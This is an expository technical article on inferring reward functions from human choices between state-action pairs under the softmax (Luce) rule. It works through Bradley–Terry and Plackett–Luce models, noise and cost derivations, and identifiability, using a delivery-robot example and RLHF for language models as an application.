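# Learning reward functions from human choices between state-action pairs under the softmax (Luce) choice rule

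## What does it mean to learn a reward from choices between state-action pairs?

Reward learning from choices is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants an artificial agent to do. The person sees a few options, each pairing a situation with an action the agent could take in it, and picks the best one. A statistical model of how people choose converts many such picks into a numerical score for every option, and a learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximize its total score. The usual model is the softmax choice rule, under which the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its score. Chatbot developers train their systems this way and call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

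### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings reward. For example, a delivery robot with a parcel stands at a junction, where it can take the pavement, take the cycle lane or cut across a lawn. The junction is the *state* s, and the three moves are the *actions* a available in it. A state together with one action, such as (junction, pavement), is a *state-action pair*. The *transition* is the change to the next state, which in general happens with some probability p(s′|s,a). In this example, the transitions are deterministic. The pavement leads to a locked gate, where the trip ends, while the lane and the lawn both lead to the customer's door. A *policy* describes how the robot acts by giving a probability for each action in each state.

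The *reward function* r(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. Suppose the robot earns 2 points on the pavement, 1 in the lane and 0 on the lawn. The pavement earns more than the lane or lawn because the robot rolls smoothly there and gets in nobody's way. Handing over the parcel at the door earns 5 and ends the trip. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1.

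The *Q-function* Q*(s,a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. With γ = 0.9, taking the lane has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. This is the highest Q-value at the junction, so it is also the junction's value, V*(s). Subtracting V*(s) from an action's Q-value gives the action's *optimal advantage*. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a measure of how much the action lowers the expected total relative to an optimal policy. The negative of the optimal advantage is the action's *regret*.

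| Action at the junction | Reward | Leads to | Q-value | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 2 | locked gate | 2 | −3.5 |
| Cycle lane | 1 | customer's door | 5.5 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | customer's door | 4.5 | −1 |

The pavement has the highest reward but the lowest advantage. Reward and advantage cannot conflict in this way in a *one-step problem*, or contextual bandit, where the action does not affect later states and the Q-value is the reward.

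### Why ask for choices

The robot's reward function is easy to write down, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the person who wrote it. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but not for a machine with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. A person could also score everything the agent does, but reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes that impractical.

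Their solution was to have people judge a small sample of behaviour, fit a reward function to the judgments, and use that function to score the rest. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for the agent to solve a range of video games and simulated robot tasks. The contractors who gave the feedback took three to five seconds to answer an average query.

The main reason to ask people for choices rather than marks out of ten is that choices take less effort. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people prefer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says more broadly that comparisons are often both easier and more reliable. For text, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparing two candidate answers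 is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

The drawback is that a choice only compares the options shown. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, points out that the chosen answer may not be correct, because it only has to beat the alternatives and all the options may be wrong.

### The softmax choice rule

Let the *choice set* consist of K state-action pairs, (s₁,a₁) to (s_K,a_K). The softmax choice rule is the assumption that the person picks pair i with probability

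P(i) = exp(β r(sᵢ,aᵢ)) / [exp(β r(s₁,a₁)) + … + exp(β r(s_K,a_K))].

The exponential gives every option a positive weight, so even a poor option has some chance, and the division makes the chances add up to 1. The number β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 every option has probability 1/K. As β grows, the pick falls on the best option almost every time. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) the same quantity appears as the "rationality parameter". (RLHF papers often use β for something else as well, the strength of a penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point.)

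Many authors leave β out, which loses no generality as long as the scale of the reward is free, since only the product βr enters the formula. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) states the rule without β for K actions in one state. A footnote adds that the options need not share a state. A query could therefore compare (junction, lane) with (door, hand over the parcel), which is why the rule concerns state-action pairs and not just actions.

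At the junction, with β = 1, the rewards 2, 1 and 0 give the weights e² = 7.389, e = 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. The person picks the pavement with probability 0.665, the lane with 0.245 and the lawn with 0.090. So even someone who follows the rule exactly chooses the worst option about one time in eleven. With β = 2, the three probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

With only two options the formula simplifies to

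P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))),

the logistic function of the reward difference. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which carries the names of the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It puts the pavement ahead of the lane with probability 0.731. The lane beats the lawn with the same probability, because the gap is again 1, and the pavement beats the lawn with probability 0.881. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of the chance that one defeats the other.

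The odds of pavement against lane are 2.72 to 1 whether or not the lawn is on offer (0.665/0.245 and 0.731/0.269 are equal up to rounding). This constancy is *Luce's choice axiom*, one of the justifications theorists have given for the rule. The rule is still an assumption about people. Its use of r is another assumption, which means that the person in this example goes by the immediate reward of each move and ignores the locked gate.

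### Three ways to put the question

The softmax rule applies whether a person chooses the better of two options, chooses the best of K, or ranks all K.

| Query | Probability of the answer | At the junction, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | logistic function of β times the reward difference | pavement over lane: 0.731 |
| One pick out of K | softmax over the K options | pavement out of three: 0.665 |
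| Full ranking | product of successive softmax picks | pavement, lane, lawn: 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486 |

Questions with two options are the simplest to answer. Knox and colleagues showed each subject 40 to 50 pairs of short routes of a delivery van on a grid, and also accepted the answers "same" and "can't tell". Some interfaces ask how strongly the person prefers one option. Lambert describes an early project that used an eight-point scale, though its developers reduced the answers to a win or loss before training. Christiano and colleagues used video clips one to two seconds long as the two options and replaced r(s,a) with the sum of the rewards along each clip, so a single state-action pair is a clip of length one. They found that people compare clips almost as fast as single states and that the clips are significantly more helpful, which counts against using single state-action pairs in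 tasks where one action is a fraction of a second of movement.

Asking people to pick one of K options suits settings that already show them several candidates. Most popular image generators show a user several pictures, and according to Lambert, their makers train on which one the user selected. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses this format with the softmax rule, and its K options may be states, actions or whole trajectories. An ordinary pick among K responses does not show whether any of them is good enough. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) addresses this by adding an option to reject every response. That option has reward 0 by convention, so a positive score means that the labeller would be more likely to accept the response than reject it if it were the only candidate.

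The *Plackett–Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person chooses a favourite from the full set by the softmax rule, removes it, and chooses again from what remains until one option is left. At the junction, the order pavement, lane, lawn has probability 0.486, and the reverse order has probability 0.090 × 0.269 = 0.024. With K = 2, the model is again the Bradley–Terry model.

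Ranking several responses takes a labeller longer than making a single choice, but it yields more information. For InstructGPT, the 2022 language model whose training became the template for later chatbots, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but these are not independent pieces of evidence. Lambert notes that comparisons under one prompt are highly correlated, and under the Plackett–Luce model the labeller makes only eight choices to produce the ranking.

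### From picks back to rewards

So far the rewards were given and the probabilities followed. A learner has the opposite problem, since it has a record of picks and no rewards. Dividing the probability of one option by that of another removes the common denominator, and taking the logarithm removes the exponential:

ln(P(i)/P(j)) = β(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The left-hand side is the *log odds* of i against j. Suppose that in 1,000 queries at the junction the person picked the pavement 665 times, the lane 245 times and the lawn 90 times. Then ln(665/245) = 1.00, ln(245/90) = 1.00 and ln(665/90) = 2.00. With β = 1, these are the gaps between the rewards 2, 1 and 0. Pair queries give the same gap between the pavement and the lane. If the person picked the pavement 731 times and the lane 269 times, the log odds would be ln(731/269) = 1.00.

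The choices determine only the differences between the rewards of actions in the same state. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would have produced the same frequencies, because a constant b(s) added to the reward of every action in the state cancels in the softmax ratio. Liu and colleagues conclude that, in general, pairwise data identify only reward differences. If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards is also undetermined, since rewards half as large with β = 2 fit equally well.

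Counting also needs a lot of data. Ten picks that split 7, 2 and 1 give gaps of 1.25 and 0.69 when the true gaps are both 1, and an option nobody has picked yet gets log odds of minus infinity. Most tasks have far more state-action pairs than anyone could query even once. Practitioners therefore fit a formula with adjustable parameters, choosing the values that make the recorded picks most probable. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the formula is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, so a pick in one state gives information about other states with similar features. Reinforcement learning then uses the fitted function as if it were the task's own reward.

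### Prompts as states, responses as actions

In a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. Lambert notes that, unlike in the robot's case, there is normally no transition, because the response does not determine which prompt comes next. The reward also applies to the whole response rather than to single words, and there is usually no discounting. A chatbot answering one prompt is therefore a one-step problem, and the conflict between reward and Q-value at the junction disappears. The conflict can return in conversations of several turns, which developers can model as longer sequences of decisions.

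Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". Another's named Cyril Ramaphosa and included a warning that its information might be out of date. The user preferred the second answer. Here s is the question, a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, and the choice is evidence that r(s,a₂) exceeds r(s,a₁). If a fitted reward function scores the second answer one point higher than the first, the softmax rule gives this choice a probability of 0.731.

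Here the preferred answer was the more accurate one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the responses differ in courtesy. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests a polite apology with an explanation, and the other advises saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it. A reward function learned from both choices puts accuracy and courtesy on the same numerical scale.

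The method is in current use. According to the September 2026 version of Lambert's book, most preference tuning for language models and other AI systems relies on Bradley–Terry models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models. Humans no longer make all the choices, because language models now act as judges in many training pipelines. The balance between human and machine judgments in the leading systems is not public, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

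## Why should choice probabilities follow a softmax of rewards?

The softmax rule makes choice probabilities proportional to the exponentials of rewards, but nothing in the idea of a reward requires this. A person who prefers the pavement to the cycle lane might pick it 60% of the time or 90%, and a learner that assumes the wrong relationship between rewards and choice probabilities will infer the wrong rewards. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations of the rule for choices between two options. Reward learning relies mainly on three arguments, which start from a condition on choice frequencies, random noise in the person's judgment, and a penalty for departing from a default. They lead to nearly the same formula but differ in how much they explain.

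### Luce's choice axiom

Let T be the full set of options and S a smaller set taken from it. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that, for every option i in S,

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over all k in S).

Under this axiom, removing options only rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If somebody fences off the lawn at the junction, the pavement's probability rises from 0.665 to 0.665/(0.665 + 0.245) = 0.731.

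The derivation also needs every probability to be greater than zero. Take any positive number κ and define vᵢ = κP_T(i). Substituting into the axiom cancels κ and leaves

P_S(i) = vᵢ / (sum of v_k over all k in S).

The numbers v form a *ratio scale*, which means that the choices determine the ratio of any two of them but not the unit. If we define rᵢ = (1/β) ln vᵢ, then vᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) and the formula becomes the softmax. Changing κ multiplies every v by the same factor, which adds the same constant to every reward and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The condition on the probabilities is needed because an option with probability zero would have a reward of minus infinity.

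Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce argued for the axiom by considering choices made in two stages. A person might first narrow the options to a group S and then choose within it. The chance of ending at option i is the chance of narrowing to S multiplied by P_S(i), the chance of choosing i from S. Luce argued that for a simple decision this product should not depend on the grouping, and the axiom follows. He also noted that the grouping probably does affect the result in complex choices. Ranking nine long chatbot answers looks more like a complex choice than a simple one.

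A learner that can only query pairs can start from a condition on pairs instead. In 1955, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that odds should multiply: if the pavement is chosen over the lane at odds of 2.72 to 1, and the lane over the lawn at the same odds, then the pavement should be chosen over the lawn at odds of 7.39 to 1. This condition leads to the Bradley–Terry model.

Luce's axiom restricts choice frequencies but does not explain what produces them, and experiments with near-duplicate options count against it. A less obvious gap in the derivation is that r = ln v is a definition. The reward could equally be defined as v itself, which would give the three moves rewards of 7.39, 2.72 and 1 instead of 2, 1 and 0. The moves keep the same order, but summing rewards over several steps can rank sequences of moves differently. A learner that sums the logarithms therefore assumes that equal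 differences in reward produce equal differences in log odds, which the axiom does not establish.

### Gumbel noise

The noise model goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who suggested in 1927 that each option produces a fluctuating impression and that people pick the option whose impression is strongest when they choose. Economists call this a random utility model. For state-action pairs, Zeng and colleagues write the impression as r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random error.

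The softmax follows if the errors are independent and all have the *Gumbel distribution*, also called the double exponential. A Gumbel error falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Its density has a single peak and a longer tail on the right. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof of a result he credits to Holman and Marley. The proof, with β included, runs as follows.

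1. The person picks the option with the largest βrᵢ + εᵢ. Write εᵢ = −ln Yᵢ. If εᵢ is Gumbel, then Yᵢ is an exponential waiting time, which exceeds y with probability exp(−y).
2. With vᵢ = exp(βrᵢ), the largest βrᵢ − ln Yᵢ belongs to the option with the largest vᵢ/Yᵢ, and so with the smallest Yᵢ/vᵢ.
3. Dividing by vᵢ speeds up the clock, so Yᵢ/vᵢ exceeds y with probability exp(−vᵢy). The density for option i finishing at time y while all the others are still running is vᵢ exp(−y(v₁ + … + v_K)).
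4. Integrating over all y from zero to infinity gives vᵢ/(v₁ + … + v_K), the softmax.

Maximizing βr + ε is the same as maximizing r + ε/β, so the inverse temperature β can be interpreted as the inverse of the size of the noise. At β = 1, the noise on each move is a standard Gumbel error, whose standard deviation of 1.28 is larger than the one-point gap between the pavement and the lane. This is why the person so often picks the lane.

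Gumbel noise is convenient because the largest of several independent Gumbel impressions is also Gumbel (University of Chicago lecture handout, 2023). A group of options therefore behaves like a single option with reward ln(sum of exp(r)), taking β = 1. The lane and the lawn together act as one option with reward ln(2.718 + 1) = 1.31. The probability of choosing the pavement over that option is the logistic function of the 0.69 gap in reward, which gives 0.665, as before.

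Yellott's theorem shows that only Gumbel noise, up to a change of location and scale, makes the model equivalent to Luce's axiom when the person chooses from every subset of a set of three or more options. The theorem assumes that errors are independent across options and have the same distribution whatever the reward, along with a mild continuity condition. Choices among three options determine the joint distribution of two differences between errors, and Yellott showed that in the Gumbel case this is enough to recover the distribution of a single error, apart from a shift.

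The theorem fails if people only ever choose between pairs. Softmax then requires only that the difference between the two errors follow a logistic distribution, and errors that aren't Gumbel can also produce that difference. One such error distribution is the Gumbel's mirror image, which has its longer tail on the left. Another is so contrived that one formula for it fills at least a page, and Yellott doubted that anyone would build a theory of choice on it. The theorem also requires independent errors, because adding the same random amount to every impression changes the noise without changing any choice. Gumbel noise can therefore explain softmax choices in a dataset of pairs, but so can other noise. Which noise is assumed begins to matter when a learner uses rewards fitted to pairs to predict a choice among nine options.

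Yellott also found that a condition weaker than Luce's axiom is enough to identify Gumbel noise among noise models of Thurstone's type. Suppose a person choosing between a cup of coffee, tea or milk is instead offered k identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every k and any rewards. It does so because the best of k Gumbel impressions has the same distribution as one impression shifted up by ln k, and the shift is the same for all three drinks.

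Because the noise distribution is asymmetric, the probabilities of picking the *worst* option generally don't follow a softmax with the signs of the rewards reversed. If the person at the junction reports the move with the weakest impression, they choose the lawn with probability 0.702, whereas that softmax gives 0.665. Luce had already proved that no noise model of this kind can satisfy his axiom for both best and worst choices while keeping the answers for pairs consistent, except when all options are equally likely. Yellott's remedy is to assume that the person reverses the rewards but not the noise. This works, but it adds an assumption about the person's mental process.

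The noise model explains more than the axiom because it offers a mechanism. How much more depends on whether the noise is real. The noise may be momentary fluctuations in one person, differences in taste between people, or features of the options that the analyst failed to record. The algebra is the same in all three cases, but the meaning of r changes. If the noise is variation between people, r describes a population and β partly measures how much its members disagree.

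### Would Gaussian noise do as well?

Thurstone used normally distributed errors. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, the probability of picking option 1 over option 2 is Φ((r₁ − r₂)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the errors. Statisticians call this the probit model and the softmax version the logit model. The scale s is free, so a fair comparison uses the value that brings the two curves closest together, which is about 1.702 when β = 1.

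| Reward gap | Gumbel noise (softmax) | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9998 |

The softmax and Thurstone curves never differ by as much as one percentage point. Combining pairs doesn't help tell them apart either. If the pavement beats the lane 73.1% of the time and the lane beats the lawn equally often, the softmax predicts that the pavement beats the lawn 88.1% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 89.1%. Even if the first two figures were known exactly, it would take about a thousand choices between the pavement and the lawn to bring the standard error of the third figure down to the size of that gap. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

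The two models differ more when the reward gap is large. At a gap of 6, the worse option wins about once in 400 choices under the softmax and once in 4,700 under Gaussian noise. A single careless click on a terrible answer therefore shifts the fitted rewards more under the Gaussian model. With three options, Gaussian noise also violates Luce's axiom, though only slightly here. Adding the lawn as a third option raises the odds of pavement against lane from 2.59 to 2.67.

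For pairs, the case for the softmax over Thurstone's Gaussian model rests mostly on convenience. The softmax has a closed formula for any number of options, whereas Gaussian noise with many options requires an integral. However, Koyejo points out in *Human Preference Models* that Gaussian errors can be correlated, so the errors for two similar options can rise and fall together. Data can occasionally favour one model, as in the line-judging experiment of *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, where Gumbel noise, which produces the softmax, fitted better.

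### A cost of departing from a default

In the cost model the randomness is deliberate, or at least worthwhile. The person has a default distribution π₀(a|s), such as a habit, and chooses a new distribution π(a|s) to maximize

(sum of π(a|s) r(s,a)) − (1/β)(sum of π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)]).

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the default. It is zero when the person follows the habit exactly and grows as π moves away from it. To find the maximum, add a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative for each action to zero:

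r(s,a) − (1/β)(ln[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] + 1) − λ = 0.

Solving for π(a|s) gives a constant times π₀(a|s) exp(βr(s,a)), and dividing by the total removes the constant:

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(βr(s,a)) / (sum of the same expression over all actions).

The objective is concave, so this is the maximum. Zeng and colleagues give the same result, but their β is the weight on the cost, which is the inverse of the β used here.

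A uniform default cancels and leaves the ordinary softmax, but any other default changes the choice probabilities. Suppose the person at the junction habitually takes the lane with probability 0.6 and the other two moves with probability 0.2 each. With β = 1 and the same rewards as before, the choice probabilities are 0.447 for the pavement, 0.493 for the lane and 0.060 for the lawn. A learner that assumed the plain softmax would infer that the lane's reward is 0.1 points higher than the pavement's, when it is actually 1 point lower. This error arises because the inferred reward of each action includes an extra term from the habit, (1/β) ln π₀(a|s).

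Where the default comes from depends on the version of the theory. *Rational inattention*, a theory from economics, supposes that people do not know what the options are worth and that learning about them has a cost. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out the case of discrete choice in 2015. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) presents this cost as the mutual information between the payoffs and the choice, which measures how much a person's pick reveals about the payoffs. An option's default is then how often the person chooses it, on average, across all the situations that could arise, so it follows from their prior beliefs. Some options can have a default of zero, and the person never considers these, however good they turn out to be. Other versions take the default as given. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with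 prior beliefs and market feedback* (2021) contrasts Matějka and McKay's cost with that of Ortega and Braun, who measured the KL divergence directly.

This derivation explains more than the other two because it gives a reason for both the mistakes and their pattern. But it requires a strong assumption about the cost of information, since only the Shannon form, built from logarithms as above, gives the logit. Fosgerau and colleagues showed that other cost functions correspond to other noise models, and that every additive random utility model produces the same choice probabilities as some model of costly information, and vice versa. We therefore cannot tell from choice frequencies alone whether a person's choices are noisy or the person is limiting how much attention they use.

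*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the plain softmax with a related calculation that requires no such cost. It assumes that the person *satisfices*, meaning that their average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε (unrelated to the noise). Of all the distributions that meet this condition, the softmax has the greatest entropy, so it adds the least information beyond the condition itself. At the junction, β = 1 corresponds to a shortfall of 0.42 points and β = 2 to 0.15.

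This argument is about what a modeller should assume in ignorance, and it would hold even if the person's decision process did not resemble optimization. It also applies to only one choice set at a time. Removing the lawn while keeping β = 1 reduces the shortfall from 0.42 to 0.27. Someone who always had the same shortfall would therefore need a different β for each set of options, whereas reward learning normally fits a single β to all of them.

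### From tone and taste to reward functions

The rule is older than most of these justifications. Ernst Zermelo published the pair version in 1928 to rate chess players, a year after Thurstone's paper. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1957 the psychologist Roger Shepard used a ratio of the same form to model how people confuse similar stimuli. Luce published his axiom in 1959, and Robin Plackett extended the rule to rankings in 1975.

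Daniel McFadden brought the softmax choice rule into economics, drawing, as he recalled in Access Magazine, on Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce. He replaced a separate score for each option with a function of its attributes, such as cost. According to Koyejo, he used such a model to predict demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it opened. A function of attributes can score an option nobody has chosen yet, which reward learning also depends on. McFadden shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2000 for this line of work. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) warned that the logit could be "used (misused)" by analysts with no reference to a theory of choice.

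Machine learning researchers adopted the formula in the 2000s to infer rewards from demonstrations, and Christiano and colleagues combined it with neural networks in 2017.

### Reward-rational choice

By 2020 researchers were learning rewards from many kinds of behaviour besides explicit picks. Jeon and colleagues proposed treating them all as softmax choices, in a formalism called *reward-rational choice*. The person chooses from a set C, which may be explicit, like two clips on a screen, or implicit, like all the things the person could have done instead. An instruction or a button press has no reward of its own, so a *grounding function* ψ translates each option into robot behaviour. The person picks option c with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected reward of ψ(c)).

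| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | either of the two trajectories shown | that trajectory |
| Demonstration | any possible trajectory | that trajectory |
| Switching off | pressing the button or leaving it alone | staying put from now on, or carrying on |
| Instruction | any instruction in the domain | a random trajectory that fits the words |
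| Hand-written reward function | any reward the designer might have written | the behaviour it produces in training |
| Praise or punishment | praise or punishment | what the robot did, or what the person expected |

Choosing between state-action pairs is the simplest case because the options are listed explicitly and need no interpretation. The formalism also covers less explicit choices, such as pressing an off switch. Suppose the robot sets off across the lawn and its owner stops it. Under the rewards used so far, crossing is worth 4.5 in total and staying put is worth 0, so with β = 1 the owner would press the button with probability 0.011. If the owner instead minds the tyre marks so much that crossing is worth −1, that probability is 0.731. One press therefore multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis over the first by about 67.

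Each piece of feedback has a probability under the same reward function, so a robot can combine different pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. This assumes the pieces are independent once the reward is known. The robot can also work out which kind of question would be most informative. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later for fine-tuning. The simulation treated every answer as error-free, so this result reflects how much the two kinds of answer can convey, not how reliably people give them.

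The weak point is the implicit choice set. Luce's axiom concerns what happens when the set changes, so an analyst who never sees the set cannot check whether the axiom holds. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the set can make the inferred reward worse. This problem matters more in their most ambitious proposal, *meta-choice*, which also treats the kind of feedback a person gives as a choice. An owner who switches the robot off when they could have steered it reveals more about what they want. But an owner who never knew the robot could be steered has not rejected steering, and a robot that assumes they knew will infer a preference that their action doesn't support.

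## What can unlimited choices reveal about rewards within one state?

Suppose the choice set is explicit, the person at the junction follows the softmax rule exactly, and the learner can repeat its questions without limit. The learner then knows every choice probability exactly. If anything about the reward is still unknown, more answers to the same questions won't reveal it. Statisticians call the study of such limits of the data *identification*.

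### What the log odds determine

Take K actions in state s, with choice probabilities p₁ to p_K, and write rᵢ for r(s,aᵢ). The proof has two steps.

1. As shown earlier, ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = β(rᵢ − rⱼ), so the probabilities determine β times every reward difference.
2. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(βr_K) gives pᵢ = exp(β(rᵢ − r_K)) / (sum of exp(β(r_k − r_K)) over all k). The right-hand side contains only β times reward differences, so the probabilities depend on nothing else.

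A reward r with inverse temperature β and a reward r′ with inverse temperature β′ produce the same choice probabilities exactly when β(rᵢ − rⱼ) = β′(r′ᵢ − r′ⱼ) for every pair of actions i and j. If β is known, the two rewards can differ only by a constant b(s) in each state, so r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + b(s). If β is unknown, the scale is also undetermined, and r′(s,a) = (β/β′)r(s,a) + b(s). Choices from smaller sets and full rankings add no information, because the same differences determine their probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves this result for pairwise choices in language models, where the constant can be any function of the prompt.

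Choices at the junction cannot distinguish rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the pavement, lane and lawn from rewards of 102, 101 and 100 or, if β is unknown, from 4, 2 and 0. They do determine the ratio of two reward gaps, even when β is unknown. In all three cases, the gap between the pavement and the lane equals the gap between the lane and the lawn. If β is the same in every state, the learner can also compare gaps between states and find, for example, that a wrong turn loses three times as much reward at one junction as at another. If β varies between states, the learner cannot make this comparison, because large log odds could come from a large gap or from a person choosing more carefully in that state (a larger β).

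### The comparison graph

When the person answers only some of the possible pair queries, the learner has to combine the answers. The *comparison graph* has a node for every state-action pair and an edge between any two that the person has compared. Log odds add up along a path in this graph. If the log odds of choosing the pavement over the lane are 1, and those of choosing the lane over the lawn are also 1, then the pavement's reward is 2/β higher than the lawn's, so the learner doesn't have to ask the person to compare those two.

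If no path connects two groups of options, the learner can add any number to all the rewards in one group without changing the probability of any recorded choice. This can happen even when all the options are in the same state. Suppose the robot could also wait or turn back, and the person compared these two moves only with each other. The learner would know which of the two was better but not whether waiting was better than the pavement. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a connected graph as a necessary condition for ranking all the options.

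Different states form separate groups for the same reason. Suppose that at the door the robot can hand over the parcel for 5 points or leave it on the step for 3. Choices at the door reveal the difference of 2, but the choice probabilities would be the same if the rewards were −5 and −7. Comparing a pair from each state reveals how the rewards in the two states relate. If the person chooses (door, leave on the step) over (junction, lane) with probability 0.881, the log odds are 2. With β = 1, handing over the parcel is therefore worth 4 points more than taking the lane. Connecting S states takes at least S − 1 such comparisons. Once the states are connected, one additive constant remains unknown for the whole reward function.

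Chatbot data usually contain no such links. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that a dataset of N responses usually contains only N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared with only one other response to the same prompt. The paper contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of competing language models. There the options are the models, and 130 of them took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, about 26,000 per model.

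Loops in the graph let the learner check the model. Under the model, the log odds from pavement to lane, lane to lawn, and lawn back to pavement must sum to zero, as they do here (1 + 1 − 2 = 0). *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general result that log odds on a connected graph fit some Bradley–Terry reward if and only if they sum to zero around every loop. Nine responses to one prompt have 36 pairwise log odds but only eight free reward gaps, so the model imposes 28 independent constraints that the data could violate. This check is unavailable for a prompt with only one comparison, because it has no loop.

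Passing the check doesn't show that the fitted score measures what the person values. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that choices influenced by a steady liking for concise answers or familiar formats also pass. Like the habit of taking the lane, such a liking adds a fixed amount to each option's score, and these amounts cancel around a loop.

### Why noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones

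A softmax chooser reveals more about rewards than a person who never makes mistakes. A person who never makes mistakes always picks the pavement over the lane and the lane over the lawn, whether the rewards are 2, 1, 0 or 10, 1, 0, so their choices reveal only *ordinal* information, meaning the order of the options. A softmax chooser makes fewer mistakes as the gap between rewards grows, so their choices also reveal *cardinal* information, meaning the relative sizes of the gaps.

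| Choice | Rewards 2, 1, 0 | Rewards 10, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement or lane, no noise | always pavement | always pavement |
| Lane or lawn, no noise | always lane | always lane |
| Pavement or lane, β = 1 | pavement 73.1% of the time | pavement 99.99% of the time |
| Lane for certain, or a coin toss between pavement and lawn, no noise | indifferent | always the coin toss |

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) studied comparisons between sequences of steps, of which a single state-action pair is the shortest nontrivial case. They showed that if a person compares all possible sequences with softmax noise and a known β, the choices determine the reward of every transition that can occur. No constant is left undetermined, because comparisons across states connect the graph and comparisons with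 an empty sequence, whose total reward is zero by definition, fix the zero point. The option to reject every response, described earlier, fixes it in a similar way.

If the person compares only complete trajectories from the starting states, the noisy answers leave slightly more of the reward function undetermined. Shifting reward between steps does not affect the choice probabilities if every trajectory's total changes by the same amount, and the answers do not constrain the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach.

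Without noise, the order in which a person ranks all possible sequences never determines the scale of the rewards. In some environments only the scale remains unknown, while in others choices can't detect any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero, such as turning 2, 1, 0 into 10, 1, 0. Longer sequences explain the difference. If the person could compare one stretch of pavement with three stretches of lane, they would pick the lanes under the first set of rewards and the pavement under the second.

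Choices between gambles can also reveal cardinal information about a perfect chooser's rewards, as the last row of the table illustrates. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences over lotteries of complete trajectories determine the reward up to scale, apart from the same ambiguities that complete trajectories leave under noise. The row also shows that an agent needs only the order of the rewards to choose between certain outcomes, but needs the relative sizes of the gaps between them when an action might end on either the pavement or the lawn.

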